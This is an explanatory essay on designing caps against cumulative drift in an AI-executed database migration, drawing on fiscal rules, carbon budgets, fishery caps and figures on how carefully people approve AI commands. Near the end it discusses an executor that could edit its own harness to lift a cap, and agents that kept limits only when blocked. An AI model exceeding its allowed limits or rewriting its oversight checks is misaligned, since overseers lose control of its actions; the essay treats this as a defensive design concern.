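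A manager can reach a higher cap faster by asking five analysts for an estimate and acting on the highest. Anyone reviewing a proposal to raise the cap should therefore ask how many estimates the company commissioned, and see all of them.

The size of the effect depends on how independent the errors are. If all five reviews used the same data and repeated the same mistake, the average would stay at 104. Real reviews probably fall in between, since they share some of their data and methods.

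Letting reviews lower the cap removes the bias. If the company always adopts the latest estimate, the cap is right on average, but it is still typically off by 10 and fluctuates between reviews. Averaging all the estimates so far works better. After five reviews, the typical error is about 4.5, and one unusually high estimate has much less influence.

### Reviewing a cap when it binds

A sensible objection to being suspicious of late reviews is that a cap has no effect when nobody is near it, so checking it then is mostly wasted effort. A cap's drawbacks also become clear only when it stops something. A company that has run into its cap knows what the last nine steps would achieve and how much drift they need, and it would be perverse to ignore that knowledge because of when it arrived.

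The information is real, but it comes from only some of the caps. A company might have many similar tasks that should each have a cap of 100, but mistakenly set half the caps at 90 and half at 110. The tasks with caps of 90 keep reaching them, so the company reviews those caps and raises them to 100. Nobody complains about the caps of 110, so they go unreviewed. The average cap rises from 100 to 105, even though every review reached the right answer.

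Scheduled reviews would also catch caps that are too high, but only if someone is responsible for holding the reviews. Google suggests reviewing a new target about once a month, then quarterly or less often once it has proved suitable, and Thurgood's model policy lists its next review date at the top. However, *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) reports a survey in which half of the companies with such targets rarely or never revised them.

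For a single migration, the company can schedule reviews by step instead of by month. Suppose it holds one after step 10, when the executor has used 30 units. If those units have cost 75 in repairs and staff time, or 2.50 each, the estimate points to a cap of 120. If they have cost 120, or 4 each, the cap should be 75. The reviewer can still act on either result, because a cap of 75 would leave 45 units for the other 30 steps. After step 31, with 92 units used, a cap of 75 would already be broken, so a reviewer could do little to tighten the cap that late.

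Ten steps are a small sample, and early drift may do less harm than later drift, so the reviewer should move the cap only part of the way towards the new estimate. She should move it by the same fraction of the gap whether she is raising or lowering it.

Sometimes people reach a cap before anybody could have known it was wrong, as happened at Fukushima. The budget holder should then separate two decisions. She needs to decide urgently whether this migration may exceed 100 units, but the decision about whether 100 is the right cap for the next one can wait for the scheduled review, when nobody is trying to save an unfinished migration.

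## Precommitment: fixed caps, escape clauses and correction rules

The manager at step 31 gives way because she is free to do whatever is best at that moment. Precommitment reduces that freedom in advance. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster described it as making one decision now to raise the chance of carrying out another later. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Elster required the binding to work through something outside the person's own mind, as the ropes did. By this definition, the manager precommits if she gives a colleague the only password that can change the cap, but not if she only promises herself before step 1 that she will be firm.

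The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in how precommitment affects other people. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagines a house buyer who makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Once the seller has seen the bet, she may as well accept $16,000. This effect matters more for a cap on drift, because a firm cap benefits the company only if it changes which plans people submit. If the company kept its precommitment secret, it would deter nobody and would still have to stop bad plans at step 31.

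### Removing an option and making it expensive

A precommitment can make breaking a limit impossible or only expensive. Ulysses could not reach the helm, but Schelling's buyer could still pay $17,000 if he was willing to lose the bet. In the migration, the harness could cut off the executor's access to both databases at 100 units. Alternatively, the company could sign an agreement to give 200 to charity whenever it raises a cap. The agreement wouldn't stop the manager at step 31, because finishing is worth 360. She would finish and pay, leaving the company 236 worse off instead of 36.

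Putting a price on loosening does have one attraction, which is that it lets through the cases where most is at stake. The trouble is that the value of finishing, $F_t = V + K_t$, includes everything the company has already spent, so near the end almost any plan looks worth a fee. The company could correct for this by charging the manager's department $K_t$ for going over. She would then do so only if

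$$V + K_t > K_t, \quad \text{that is, if } V > 0.$$

After step 31, she would face a charge of 396 to continue the bad plan. Finishing it would be worth only 360, so she would stop. After the same spending, finishing a plan worth 60 overall would be worth 456, so she would pay the charge and continue.

A price works only if whoever can waive it isn't tempted to. Here the manager's boss has good reason to waive the charge, because a charge between departments costs the company as a whole nothing, and the company still gains 360 from finishing the bad plan.

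### Why a plain cap can be the best rule

Removing options is risky when somebody may learn something useful later. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, worked out which options are worth removing. Their main example is a person who wants to save but is tempted to spend, and they show that the same mathematics applies to a government.

Each year the government learns how much the country needs public services. Citizens can't observe this need, and the government values spending more than they do. Let $g$ be spending on services, $c$ what citizens keep for themselves, $y$ the total available, and $\theta$ the need. Citizens want the highest value of

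$$\theta U(g) + W(c), \quad \text{with } g + c \le y,$$

while the government wants the highest value of

$$\frac{\theta}{\beta} U(g) + W(c), \quad \text{with } 0 < \beta < 1.$$

$U$ and $W$ have diminishing returns, and a smaller $\beta$ means a stronger bias. Before anyone knows $\theta$, citizens choose which levels of spending to allow, but they can't pay the government to choose a particular level.

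The best rule always includes a ceiling. If $\bar\theta$ is the greatest possible need, a government whose need is above $\beta\bar\theta$ wants more than citizens would want in any circumstances. Letting such governments choose different amounts would only let them overspend by different amounts, so citizens do better to hold them all to the same figure. Amador and colleagues show that the cap should bind at somewhat lower needs too. If $\theta_p$ is the lowest need at which it binds, then, unless the bias is so strong that it binds at every need,

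$$\frac{\theta_p}{\beta} = E[\theta \mid \theta \ge \theta_p].$$

The cap should be set at the level citizens would choose if they knew only that the need was great enough for the cap to bind.

For example, suppose $y$ is 180, $U$ and $W$ are logarithms, needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and $\beta$ is 0.8. The equation then gives $\theta_p = 1$ and a cap of 100.

| Need | Spending citizens want | Spending the government wants | Spending under the cap |
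|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | 69 | 69 |
| 0.75 | 77 | 87 | 87 |
| 1.00 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| 1.50 | 108 | 117 | 100 |

When the need is 1.50, the cap blocks 8 units of spending that citizens would have approved. This does not show that the cap is wrong, because raising it to 108 would allow even more overspending in the years when the need was between 1 and 1.25. A budget holder who raises a cap whenever it blocks worthwhile spending will end up with one that is too high.

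A stronger bias calls for a tighter cap. If $\beta$ falls to 0.5, the best cap in this example is 90, and the government spends exactly that every year.

Citizens do best to let the government spend any amount below the cap, provided that the likelihood of each need doesn't drop too steeply as needs rise. The condition is that $F(\theta) + (1-\beta)\theta f(\theta)$ must not decrease up to $\theta_p$, where $f$ is the density of needs and $F$ the share of needs below $\theta$. With $\beta$ at 0.8, the density may fall by up to 6 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in need. If citizens also forbade spending between 75 and 85, some governments that would have chosen a figure in that range would spend 75 instead, which is good for citizens, and others would spend 85, which is bad. If slightly lower needs are much more common than slightly higher ones, more governments drop than rise, and a cap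 with a gap beneath it is better than a plain cap. For a mild bias, nearly any distribution meets the condition.

An executor is in a similar position to this government. It knows more than the manager about how much drift each step needs, and if its developers trained it to finish tasks, it probably puts too much weight on finishing. With a plain cap, the manager doesn't have to judge explanations she can't check.

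The model doesn't fit the migration perfectly, though. It assumes diminishing returns, so a cap blocks the least valuable spending, but in the migration the last 12 units of drift determine whether the company gets the whole 450. The model fits much better if the company moves its customers one region at a time. It also assumes that citizens can enforce the cap perfectly.

### When penalties are limited

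*Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2019) drops the assumption of perfect enforcement. In their model, the government can always borrow as much as it likes, and society can only punish it afterwards. Punishment hurts both the government and society, and its severity is limited. Halac and Yared give the example of Chile, where the government broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next administration in effect punished the breach by ignoring the rule as well.

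Society should then use either the full penalty or none. Milder penalties would do less damage each time they were imposed, but the full penalty keeps the government within the limit over the widest range of needs. If even the full penalty is too weak to enforce the ideal cap, society must choose between a looser cap that the government always keeps and a tighter one that it sometimes breaks. In the example above, a cap of 105 needs a penalty only about half as severe as a cap of 100 does.

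In the migration, loosening the cap would do little to make a weak penalty sufficient. Wherever the cap binds late in the task, finishing is worth hundreds, because none of the 450 has arrived yet. If the company moves one region at a time, finishing after step 31 is worth only about 22, so a penalty of 30 would be enough. A company that can't punish its managers severely should therefore reduce their temptation to exceed the cap.

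### The deficit targets of 1985

In 1985, the US Congress passed Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, which set a maximum federal deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991. The penalty for a forecast deficit too far over the target (more than $10 billion, in most years) was automatic spending cuts to close the gap. Half the cuts would come from defence and half from other programmes, although Social Security and several others were exempt. Congress passed the law together with an increase in the debt ceiling.

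| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985, $ billion | Target set in 1987, $ billion | Actual deficit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |
| 1992 | | 28 | 290 |
| 1993 | | 0 | 255 |

In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism that triggered the cuts because it gave the deciding role to the Comptroller General, whom Congress could remove from office. The court held that such an officer could not exercise executive power. Congress repaired the mechanism in 1987 by giving that role to the president's budget office. In the same law it postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993 and raised the 1988 deficit target by $36 billion, although the repair didn't require higher targets.

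The law also compared each target with a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year. If the forecast met the target, there was no penalty when the actual deficit turned out larger, and nobody had to make up the excess later. Optimistic forecasts were therefore very useful to both Congress and the president. By 1990 the gap between the deficit and the target was too large to hide with optimistic forecasts, and the law called for cuts of roughly $85 billion in a single year. Congress and President George H. W. Bush instead agreed on a package of tax increases and spending cuts. They replaced the system with caps on annual spending and a pay-as-you-go rule, the forerunner of the 2010 scorecards.

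Deficits were about $70 billion lower in 1987 to 1989 than in 1986. The law's threat of automatic cuts may have helped, although the 1986 tax reform also brought in some one-off revenue. But the threat became less credible as the required cuts grew, because large cuts would have been so disruptive that hardly anybody expected the government to carry them out.

### Escape clauses

Many governments now write some flexibility into their rules. An escape clause lets a government exceed a cap under specified conditions, such as a war or a deep recession. It differs from an ordinary override because the conditions are agreed in advance.

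Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, show when an escape clause improves on a plain cap. In their model, the principal can check the agent's claim at a cost. If that cost is low enough, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause, so the agent may either stay below the cap without explanation or ask for a check and receive what it really needs. In the earlier example, a government with a need of 1.50 would ask, because a check would let it spend 108 instead of 100. One with a need of 1.10 wants 104 but would not ask, because a check would allow it only 94. The rule therefore deters most unjustified requests, provided that the check is accurate and can lower the figure as well as raise it. When the cost of checking is higher, they find that it may be best to require a check only for a middle range of actions.

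*Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025), a study for the International Monetary Fund, covers fiscal rules in 122 economies. These rules set numerical limits on deficits, debt or spending. In practice, many of their escape clauses specify what activates them but not how long they last. Governments have often extended suspensions of the rules by three to four years, even after the emergency had passed. More than two-thirds of the countries have revised their rules since the pandemic. Four years after it, about 40 per cent of advanced economies and 60 per cent of emerging and developing ones still had deficits above their limits, typically by 2 to 2.5 per cent of national output.

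On average, about 60 per cent of countries comply with their fiscal rules. The rate depends partly on whether a country that has activated its escape clause counts as complying, and Acalin and colleagues calculate it both ways. It is also little evidence of whether the rules work, because nobody knows how much these governments would have borrowed without them. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso-Albarran, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that countries with stronger rules show more fiscal discipline, but governments that already intend to be careful may be more willing to adopt strong rules. The underlying data mainly describe what the rules require on paper, as *Fiscal Rules Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains.

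For the migration, an escape clause should state the condition, the most extra drift it allows, when it expires and who checks the claim. "The executor may exceed the cap if this is necessary to complete the migration" would be useless, because every late request would qualify. "The executor may use up to 15 more units if the supplier withdraws the old database before step 40" is much better, because anyone can check whether the withdrawal happened and the executor can't cause it. An executor could easily trigger a condition such as "if stopping would interrupt customer service" by starting the switch-over early.

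### Correction rules

An escape clause allows the total to exceed the cap, and a correction rule requires it to fall back below the cap by a stated time. Most countries in the IMF's data have no correction rule, which may help explain why so many are still over their limits.

Acalin and colleagues studied six countries whose rules require specific budget measures when debt passes set thresholds: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. They measured how the rules affected each country's spread, the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a riskier government. Six months after the countries approved their rules, spreads were on average about 30 basis points (0.3 percentage points) lower than in a comparison group, and after a year they were about 75 basis points lower. A government that borrowed 10 billion at 75 basis points less would save 75 million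 a year.

The team compared each country with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other countries chosen to resemble it before the change. They also ran the comparison on countries outside the six, using the same dates, to see whether a gap would appear anyway. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but six countries is a very small sample, and a government that adopts a strict rule may be making other reforms that investors like. The rule probably contributed to the lower spreads, but it's hard to say how much.

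Spreads also reflect investors' expectations, so they are relevant to credibility. But a fall in spreads in the first year doesn't show that a government will carry out the correction when it is painful.

Governments are more likely to follow a correction rule that takes effect in stages. Slovakia's rule freezes public sector wages when debt passes 53 per cent of national output and requires further spending cuts above 55 per cent. A government is less tempted to cancel a wage freeze than a single enormous cut at the end, like the one the US Congress cancelled in 1990.

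For a cumulative cap, the size of the correction matters most, because a rule limits the total only if it requires the government to offset past overruns. Suppose a government may run a deficit of 10 a year and runs 14 for three years. Under some rules, it complies again as soon as it returns to 10. Under others, including those of Germany, Grenada and Jamaica, it must also make up some or all of the accumulated excess of 12.

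A correction can also come due at a bad time. Governments tend to exceed their debt limits during recessions, when spending cuts do the most damage, and an executor might have to start undoing its departures in the middle of the switch-over. The rule should therefore set a deadline a few steps away and let the executor choose a sensible point before then to make the correction.

### The Swiss debt brake

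Switzerland keeps a running account of its deviations. Its debt brake allows the federal government to spend only what it collects, after adjusting for the economic cycle, as the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Debt brake (Financial policy, foundations)* (2025) explains. If $R$ is expected receipts and $k$ is a factor that rises above 1 when the economy is running below capacity, the ceiling on ordinary spending is

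$$E = kR.$$

For 2027 the factor is 1.007, which permits a deficit of 653 million Swiss francs (CHF), according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration's *Compliance with the debt brake* (2026). In a boom the factor falls below 1 and the government has to run a surplus. The formula makes these adjustments automatically, so nobody has to request them.

At the end of each year, Swiss officials compare the actual result with what the formula allowed and debit any excess deficit to a "compensation account". In 2023, the rule permitted a deficit of CHF 0.2 billion and the government ran one of 0.7 billion, so they debited about 0.4 billion, after rounding. The government must make up any shortfall in the account, and if the shortfall exceeds 6 per cent of spending, it must bring it back within that limit in the next three annual budgets. An optimistic forecast therefore only delays the correction,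 whereas under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings it allowed the government to avoid one altogether.

The account was more than CHF 20 billion in credit at the end of 2023 because the government had usually done better than the rule required. This credit is not a cash reserve for hard times. Alliance Sud, a Swiss advocacy group that criticises the brake, points out that past surpluses had to go towards paying off debt, so the government borrowed to fund its pandemic aid.

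The brake has an escape clause for events like pandemics and natural disasters. Spending under the clause goes into a separate "amortisation account", and the government ordinarily has six years to make up the shortfall. During the pandemic, the government expected the shortfall to reach CHF 25 to 30 billion by the end of 2022. Swissinfo reports that the government proposed to extend the deadline to 2035, with four more years in special circumstances. It planned to use CHF 1.3 billion a year from the Swiss National Bank and about CHF 1 billion a year in unspent budgets and surpluses. A revised budget law took effect in February 2023, and officials now credit surpluses in the ordinary budget to the amortisation account.

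Repayment has been slow. In 2024 a surplus of CHF 1.3 billion went into the account but CHF 0.9 billion of new extraordinary spending came out, leaving a shortfall of CHF 26.8 billion, according to the Swiss Federal Finance Administration. At that rate, repayment would take more than 60 years. Clearing the account by 2035 would require about CHF 2.4 billion a year. The outlook for 2027 includes only CHF 333 million in additional distributions from the National Bank.

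Extending the repayment deadline loosens the cap. Even so, the Swiss have handled their overrun much better than Congress handled its pay-as-you-go balance, because they still count the full amount. They could also have used the CHF 20 billion credit in one account to cancel most of the shortfall in the other, leaving less than CHF 7 billion to repay, but by the end of 2024 they had not used any of it.

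This strictness has drawbacks. Swissinfo's *The Swiss welfare state is ‘not about to be dismantled’* describes plans to save CHF 3 to 4.5 billion a year from 2027, affecting childcare, research and much else. In the same article, the economists Marius Brülhart and Nils Soguel argue for revising the debt brake. Net debt is about 17 per cent of national output, so it is reasonable to ask why Switzerland should hurry to make these savings.

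A company that runs many migrations could keep a similar account. If the current migration ends at 112 units, the next would get a cap of 88, or the next three would get 96 each. This wouldn't repair the reports broken in the current migration, but the manager could no longer exceed the cap without lowering later ones. It wouldn't help a company that has only one database to move.

### Keeping enough headroom for a safe stop

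A serious objection to a hard cap is that stopping an executor partway can be dangerous. Suppose the executor has used 84 units after step 28, and step 29 begins the switch-over by sending new orders to the new database while old invoices stay in the old one. If the harness stops everything at 100 units, staff may be unable to match payments with orders. The manager would then be right to raise the cap, and for a better reason than money.

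The company can avoid this by reserving some headroom for stopping. Let $S_t$ be the least further drift needed to reach a safe stopping point after step $t$. The harness should allow the next step only if

$$H_{t+1} \ge S_{t+1},$$

where the headroom $H_{t+1}$ already excludes drift that the executor has made unavoidable. Before step 29 the executor could stop safely with 2 units of tidying up. After it, the executor would have to bring the new orders back to the old database. That would take 15 units, since it departs from a plan to move them.

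| | Headroom | Needed for a safe stop |
|---|---|---|
| After step 28 | 16 | 2 |
| After step 29, which uses 3 units | 13 | 15 |

A harness that checked only headroom would allow step 29, because 3 is less than 16. With the reserve, it blocks the step while stopping is still easy. Pilots plan fuel in much the same way, turning back while they can still reach an airport.

Finishing also counts as a safe stop, so if the executor needs 4 more units to finish after step 38 and 15 to go back, the reserve is 4. The executor can't exploit this by rushing past the point of no return, because before every step the harness requires enough headroom either to finish or to go back.

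A manager who is short of headroom will be tempted to use the reserve for ordinary work, so the harness should release it only for actions on a list agreed before step 1, such as restoring a backup or redirecting orders. If finishing is the shortest safe route, the list should include only the steps needed to finish. Someone other than the executor should estimate $S_t$, and the company should rehearse the rollback on a copy of the database, since an untested procedure may well take 30 units instead of 15.

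Reserving headroom leaves less for the work itself. The company shouldn't automatically add 15 units to the cap to compensate, because drift used for stopping does as much harm as any other drift. Once stopping is safe, the manager can no longer say that she had to raise the cap to protect customers, but she still has a financial temptation to raise it, because finishing may be worth hundreds.

### Who can rewrite the harness

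All of these arrangements run on software that somebody can change. If the manager can edit the file that sets the cap at 100, the hard stop binds her no more than a resolution would. The company could let only the platform team edit the file, but the manager's boss may be able to give her that team's permissions. A rule about who may change the cap needs another rule about who may change that rule, and so on.

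In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster came to doubt that constitutions resemble Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, partly because the people who write them are often binding others, and partly because little outside a society can hold it to its commitments. Congress could rewrite Gramm-Rudman-Hollings by passing another law. The Swiss put the principle of a balanced budget in their constitution, which is harder to amend, but left the repayment rules in an ordinary law, which they revised after the pandemic.

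Precommitment is still useful despite the regress, because a rule needs to last only as long as the temptation. If the last nine steps of the migration take two days and any change to the harness takes a week, the cap will hold for this migration even though the company could abolish it next month. A permanent cap would be a mistake anyway, since the company may discover that the right cap was 120.

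An executor may be able to remove its own constraints, which Ulysses could not do. In Heng's experiment, the agents stayed within 20 runs only when the harness blocked the 21st, and that would not have worked if they could have edited the harness. The company should keep the cap, the counting rules and the log on a system that the executor has no permission to change. It should also verify at every checkpoint that the harness in use is the approved version. An executor that repairs software as part of its task needs particular care, because changing the harness could look like one more repair.

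Someone will be able to change the cap before step 40, if only by switching the harness off, but the company can choose who. Moving the password from the manager to a platform team changes very little if that team's bonus also depends on finishing the migration.

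## Independent budget holders

A budget holder is independent if the people who want the cap loosened can't reward, punish or mislead her. Her independence depends on the powers the company gives her and on what protects her when she uses them.

### Powers and safeguards

The company could give somebody outside the project any of four powers over the cap.

| Power | What she does in the migration | What the manager can still do alone |
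|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Counts the drift and reports the total | Loosen the cap, but not in secret |
| Advise | Recommends granting or refusing a request | Loosen the cap against her advice |
| Veto | Blocks a request | Refuse a request, but not grant one |
| Decide | Grants or refuses a request | Only ask |

Someone who only monitors or advises isn't a budget holder, because the manager keeps all the authority. If that person has a veto, the two share the authority. A veto suits a cap on drift quite well, since the cap can't rise unless both agree.

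Any of these powers needs three safeguards. First, someone other than the manager should choose the budget holder before step 1, because by step 31 the manager would know whom to pick for a lenient answer. Second, the budget holder should be protected from removal at least until the migration is over. The US Supreme Court struck down the trigger for the 1985 deficit cuts because Congress could remove the Comptroller General, even though it had never done so. Third, she should have her own source of information, because the manager largely controls her answer if she learns from the manager how much drift is left.

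### Choosing someone stricter

An independent budget holder who shares the company's priorities would still raise the cap at step 31, because finishing is worth 360 to the company. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed delegating such decisions to someone with different priorities.

His subject was central banking. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. The central bank can then raise employment for a while by allowing more inflation than they expected. But workers know this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra employment.

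In a simplified version of his model, $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expect, and $\varepsilon$ is a shock to employment that nobody foresees. Employment, measured from its normal level, is $x = \pi - \pi^e + \varepsilon$. Society would like it to be $k$ above normal and wants the lowest average value of

$$\pi^2 + (x - k)^2.$$

It appoints a central banker who minimises $\pi^2 + w(x-k)^2$ instead. If $w$ is below 1, she cares less about employment, relative to inflation, than society does. Once people have worked out what to expect from her, inflation is

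$$\pi = wk - \frac{w}{1+w}\,\varepsilon.$$

A stricter banker therefore produces less inflation on average but offsets less of each shock. Suppose $k$ is 1 and the shocks have a variance of 3.375. The table gives society's losses, leaving out a constant that is the same in each row.

| Banker's weight on employment, $w$ | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as society's) | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.69 |
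| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 3.38 | 3.38 |

Here the best banker gives employment half the weight that society does. One who ignores employment altogether is worse than one who shares society's priorities. Rogoff showed that, in general, the ideal appointee is stricter than society but still gives employment some weight. Society's own weight is the best one for handling shocks, and small departures from the best choice do little harm, so a slightly stricter banker handles shocks almost as well.

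For the migration, a stricter budget holder would count each unit of drift at more than the 3 it costs the company. If she counts it at $p$, finishing after step 31 is worth $450 - 30 - 20p$ to her, so she refuses only if $p$ is above 21, which is seven times the true cost. Such a person would be hard to find, and she would also turn down nearly every justified request.

The idea works much better if the company moves its customers one region at a time. Finishing the last region is worth $112.50 - 30 - 20p$, and the budget holder refuses if $p$ is above about 4.1. If she counts each unit at 4.50, she would refuse a request for 20 units but could still grant one for up to 18.

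For an all-or-nothing task, the company would do better to have her ask a different question: would it have approved the whole plan before step 1 if it had known what it knows now? This question separates a correction from erosion. She would then refuse the bad plan, but if a unit of drift turned out to cost 2.50, the same plan would be worth 20 and she would agree. She doesn't need an unusual preference for strictness, but the company has to judge her by how well she answers the question, not by how many migrations finish. It also has to accept losing 396 when she stops a bad plan late, and make it expensive for the manager to replace her.

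### Fiscal councils

Many governments have appointed fiscal councils to watch over their budgets. Acalin and colleagues count 54 at the end of 2024, and the IMF says their number has more than doubled since 2010. Most of them monitor and advise. Alonso-Albarran and colleagues find that 78 per cent monitor whether the government follows its fiscal rules, 81 per cent assess its forecasts and 74 per cent make policy recommendations. Only 31 per cent prepare their own forecasts, and only a handful of governments have to use their council's forecasts. Under a "comply or explain" rule, a government can use its own forecast if it publicly justifies the difference.

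The councils typically have strong formal protections, including legal autonomy, some security of funding, and a right to timely information. Members serve four to nine years on average, often longer than a government lasts. However, most councils allow reappointment, so a member who wants a second term may have a reason not to annoy the people who grant it. Alonso-Albarran and colleagues also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a council is independent in practice.

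Stronger councils are associated with somewhat better results. Acalin and colleagues compared deficits and debt with forecasts made a year earlier in 140 countries between 2000 and 2023. Deficit overshoots were 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of national output smaller with a fairly strong set of rules or council (at the 75th percentile) than with a fairly weak one (at the 25th). For debt, the difference was 0.6 to 2 points. In a smaller sample of 64 countries, more effective councils were associated with breaches of debt limits that were smaller by about 1.5 per cent of a country's usual debt, or 0.9 points of output for a country whose debt is usually 60 per cent of output.

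For several reasons, these figures should not be read as the effect of having a council. Governments that already mean to be careful may be the ones that choose strong councils, as with strong fiscal rules. Countries with strong councils also tend to have strong rules, with a correlation of 0.55, and the team estimated the effect of each separately, so the figure for councils may include some of the effect of the rules. Part of that correlation arises because the index of rule strength gives points for monitoring by an independent council. Finally, Acalin and colleagues call a factor "robust" if its t-statistic is above 1. The usual threshold is about 2, and a factor with no effect would pass the lower one roughly a third of the time.

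The data also can't show whether a veto works better than advice. Alonso-Albarran and colleagues' index gives a council the top mark for influence over the budget if it can stall the process or if the government has to hold formal hearings with it.

### The UK Climate Change Committee

The UK has five-year carbon budgets like those Scotland adopted in 2024. If the UK emits less than a budget allows, ministers may add the surplus to the next budget after hearing from the Climate Change Committee, which has to advise them but can't block the transfer.

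Ministers defend this option as a reward for cutting emissions early. Without it, a government that is well below its limit gains nothing under the budgets from further cuts before the period ends. This argument does not apply to a surplus that has other causes. The second budget, for 2013 to 2017, ended with 384 million tonnes to spare. In February 2019, the Climate Change Committee's *Carry-forward of surplus emissions* attributed this very largely to accounting changes in the EU's emissions trading system and the lasting effects of the recession. The committee added that it had recommended the size of each budget on the assumption that nothing would be carried forward, and that the existing budgets were already too loose.

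In June the government carried forward 88 million tonnes anyway. The minister, Chris Skidmore, called it a reserve that would act "solely as a contingency" against changes in the way emissions are measured, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*. Utility Week cites a report that the chancellor had prompted the move, and quotes the chairs of two parliamentary committees, who criticised ministers for going against "explicit and repeated advice".

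The reserve was more justified than its critics acknowledged. The UK government's *Annual Statement of Emissions for 2019* (2021) records that a new method of counting peatland emissions added 15 to 19 million tonnes a year. That is 75 to 95 million tonnes over a five-year budget, so a reserve of 88 million would keep the budget about as strict as before. But the government raised the third budget from 2,544 to 2,632 million tonnes, when it could have left the limit alone and published the count under both methods. It later told the committee that it would not use the reserve.

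The third budget ended in 2022 with an even larger surplus of 391 million tonnes. Adding all of it to the fourth budget would have raised that limit from 1,950 to 2,341 million tonnes, or 468 million a year. The country emitted 406 million tonnes in 2022, so it could have increased its emissions by 15 per cent and stayed within the law (Gabbatiss, 2024, *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses ‘surplus’*). The Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024) attributed most of the surplus to an EU decision and the pandemic. It advised "unequivocally" against carrying the surplus forward, and this time ministers carried none of it forward.

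The committee therefore had considerable influence for a body that can only advise. But its advice was easy to follow. In the UK government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget* (2024), the minister explained that the country was on track to emit less than the fourth budget allowed, even without the surplus. Nobody knows whether ministers would have followed the advice if they had been about to exceed that budget. In Scotland, where a target was out of reach, the same committee's honest assessment helped ministers abolish it. A company that appoints an independent adviser should expect the adviser to recommend a higher cap sometimes.

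### Turtles and swordfish

The cap on Hawaii's shallow-set longline fishery is closer to a cap on drift, because it limits a side effect. The boats hang baited hooks near the surface to catch swordfish and sometimes hook loggerhead or leatherback turtles, which are protected species. The US National Marine Fisheries Service closed the fishery in 2001 after a lawsuit and reopened it in 2004 with new hooks and bait, an observer on every trip, and a yearly cap for each species on how many turtles the fleet could hook or entangle. If the fleet reached either cap, it had to stop for the rest of the year.

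| | What happened | Loggerhead cap | Leatherback cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Fishery reopens | 17 | 16 |
| March 2006 | Fleet reaches the loggerhead cap and stops | 17 | 16 |
| January 2010 | Service raises the loggerhead cap | 46 | 16 |
| Early 2011 | Court settlement restores the old cap | 17 | 16 |
| November 2011 | Fleet reaches the leatherback cap and stops | 17 | 16 |
| November 2012 | Service raises both caps | 34 | 26 |
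| May 2018 | Settlement closes the fishery for the year and lowers the loggerhead cap | 17 | 26 |
| March 2019 | Fleet reaches the loggerhead cap and stops | 17 | 26 |
| September 2020 | Service removes the fleet's loggerhead cap | none | 16 |

The cap held when the fleet reached it in 2006, 2011 and 2019. One reason is probably that stopping doesn't destroy the value of earlier work. The swordfish already landed have been sold, so the fleet loses only the rest of the season when the fishery closes. Because of the observers, the Service also didn't have to rely on what the crews chose to report.

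Between closures, however, the Service repeatedly loosened the cap. It had grounds to do so, since its biologists had concluded that the higher numbers would not endanger the survival of either species. But the proposals came through a regional council that includes members of the fishing industry, and the first came after the fleet had lost most of a year to a closure.

Environmental groups sued over both increases. The first case ended in a settlement, which the boat owners' association challenged and a federal appeals court upheld in 2012. In the second case, the same court ruled in December 2017 that the Service had not justified its conclusion about loggerheads, because the Service's own model predicted their numbers would fall.

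The court acted as an independent veto holder. Federal judges serve for life and have no stake in swordfish fishing. But they can act only when somebody sues, they depend heavily on the agency's records, and they are slow. The first increase lasted about a year, and the second more than five.

In 2020 the Service replaced the fleet's loggerhead cap with a limit of five per trip. A boat that reaches it has to return to port. Boats could hook four loggerheads on each of twenty trips, 80 in total, without reaching the limit. If the total exceeds what the biologists expected, the Service has to review the fishery again, but the fleet doesn't automatically have to stop at any fixed number.

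### How carefully people approve AI actions

Giving a person the decision helps only if she looks at what she is approving. The best figures on this come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an AI system that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user's permission before running many commands. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an automated check called auto mode would replace most of these requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the company's evidence.

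Users approved 97 per cent of permission requests, but that figure alone proves little because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers also became less careful as they went on, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

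Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the figures support a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone protecting a real database. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The true rate for users could be well above 13.6 per cent, but it would have to be several times higher before one could rely on it. The decline over a session also fits most people's experience of clicking through warnings.

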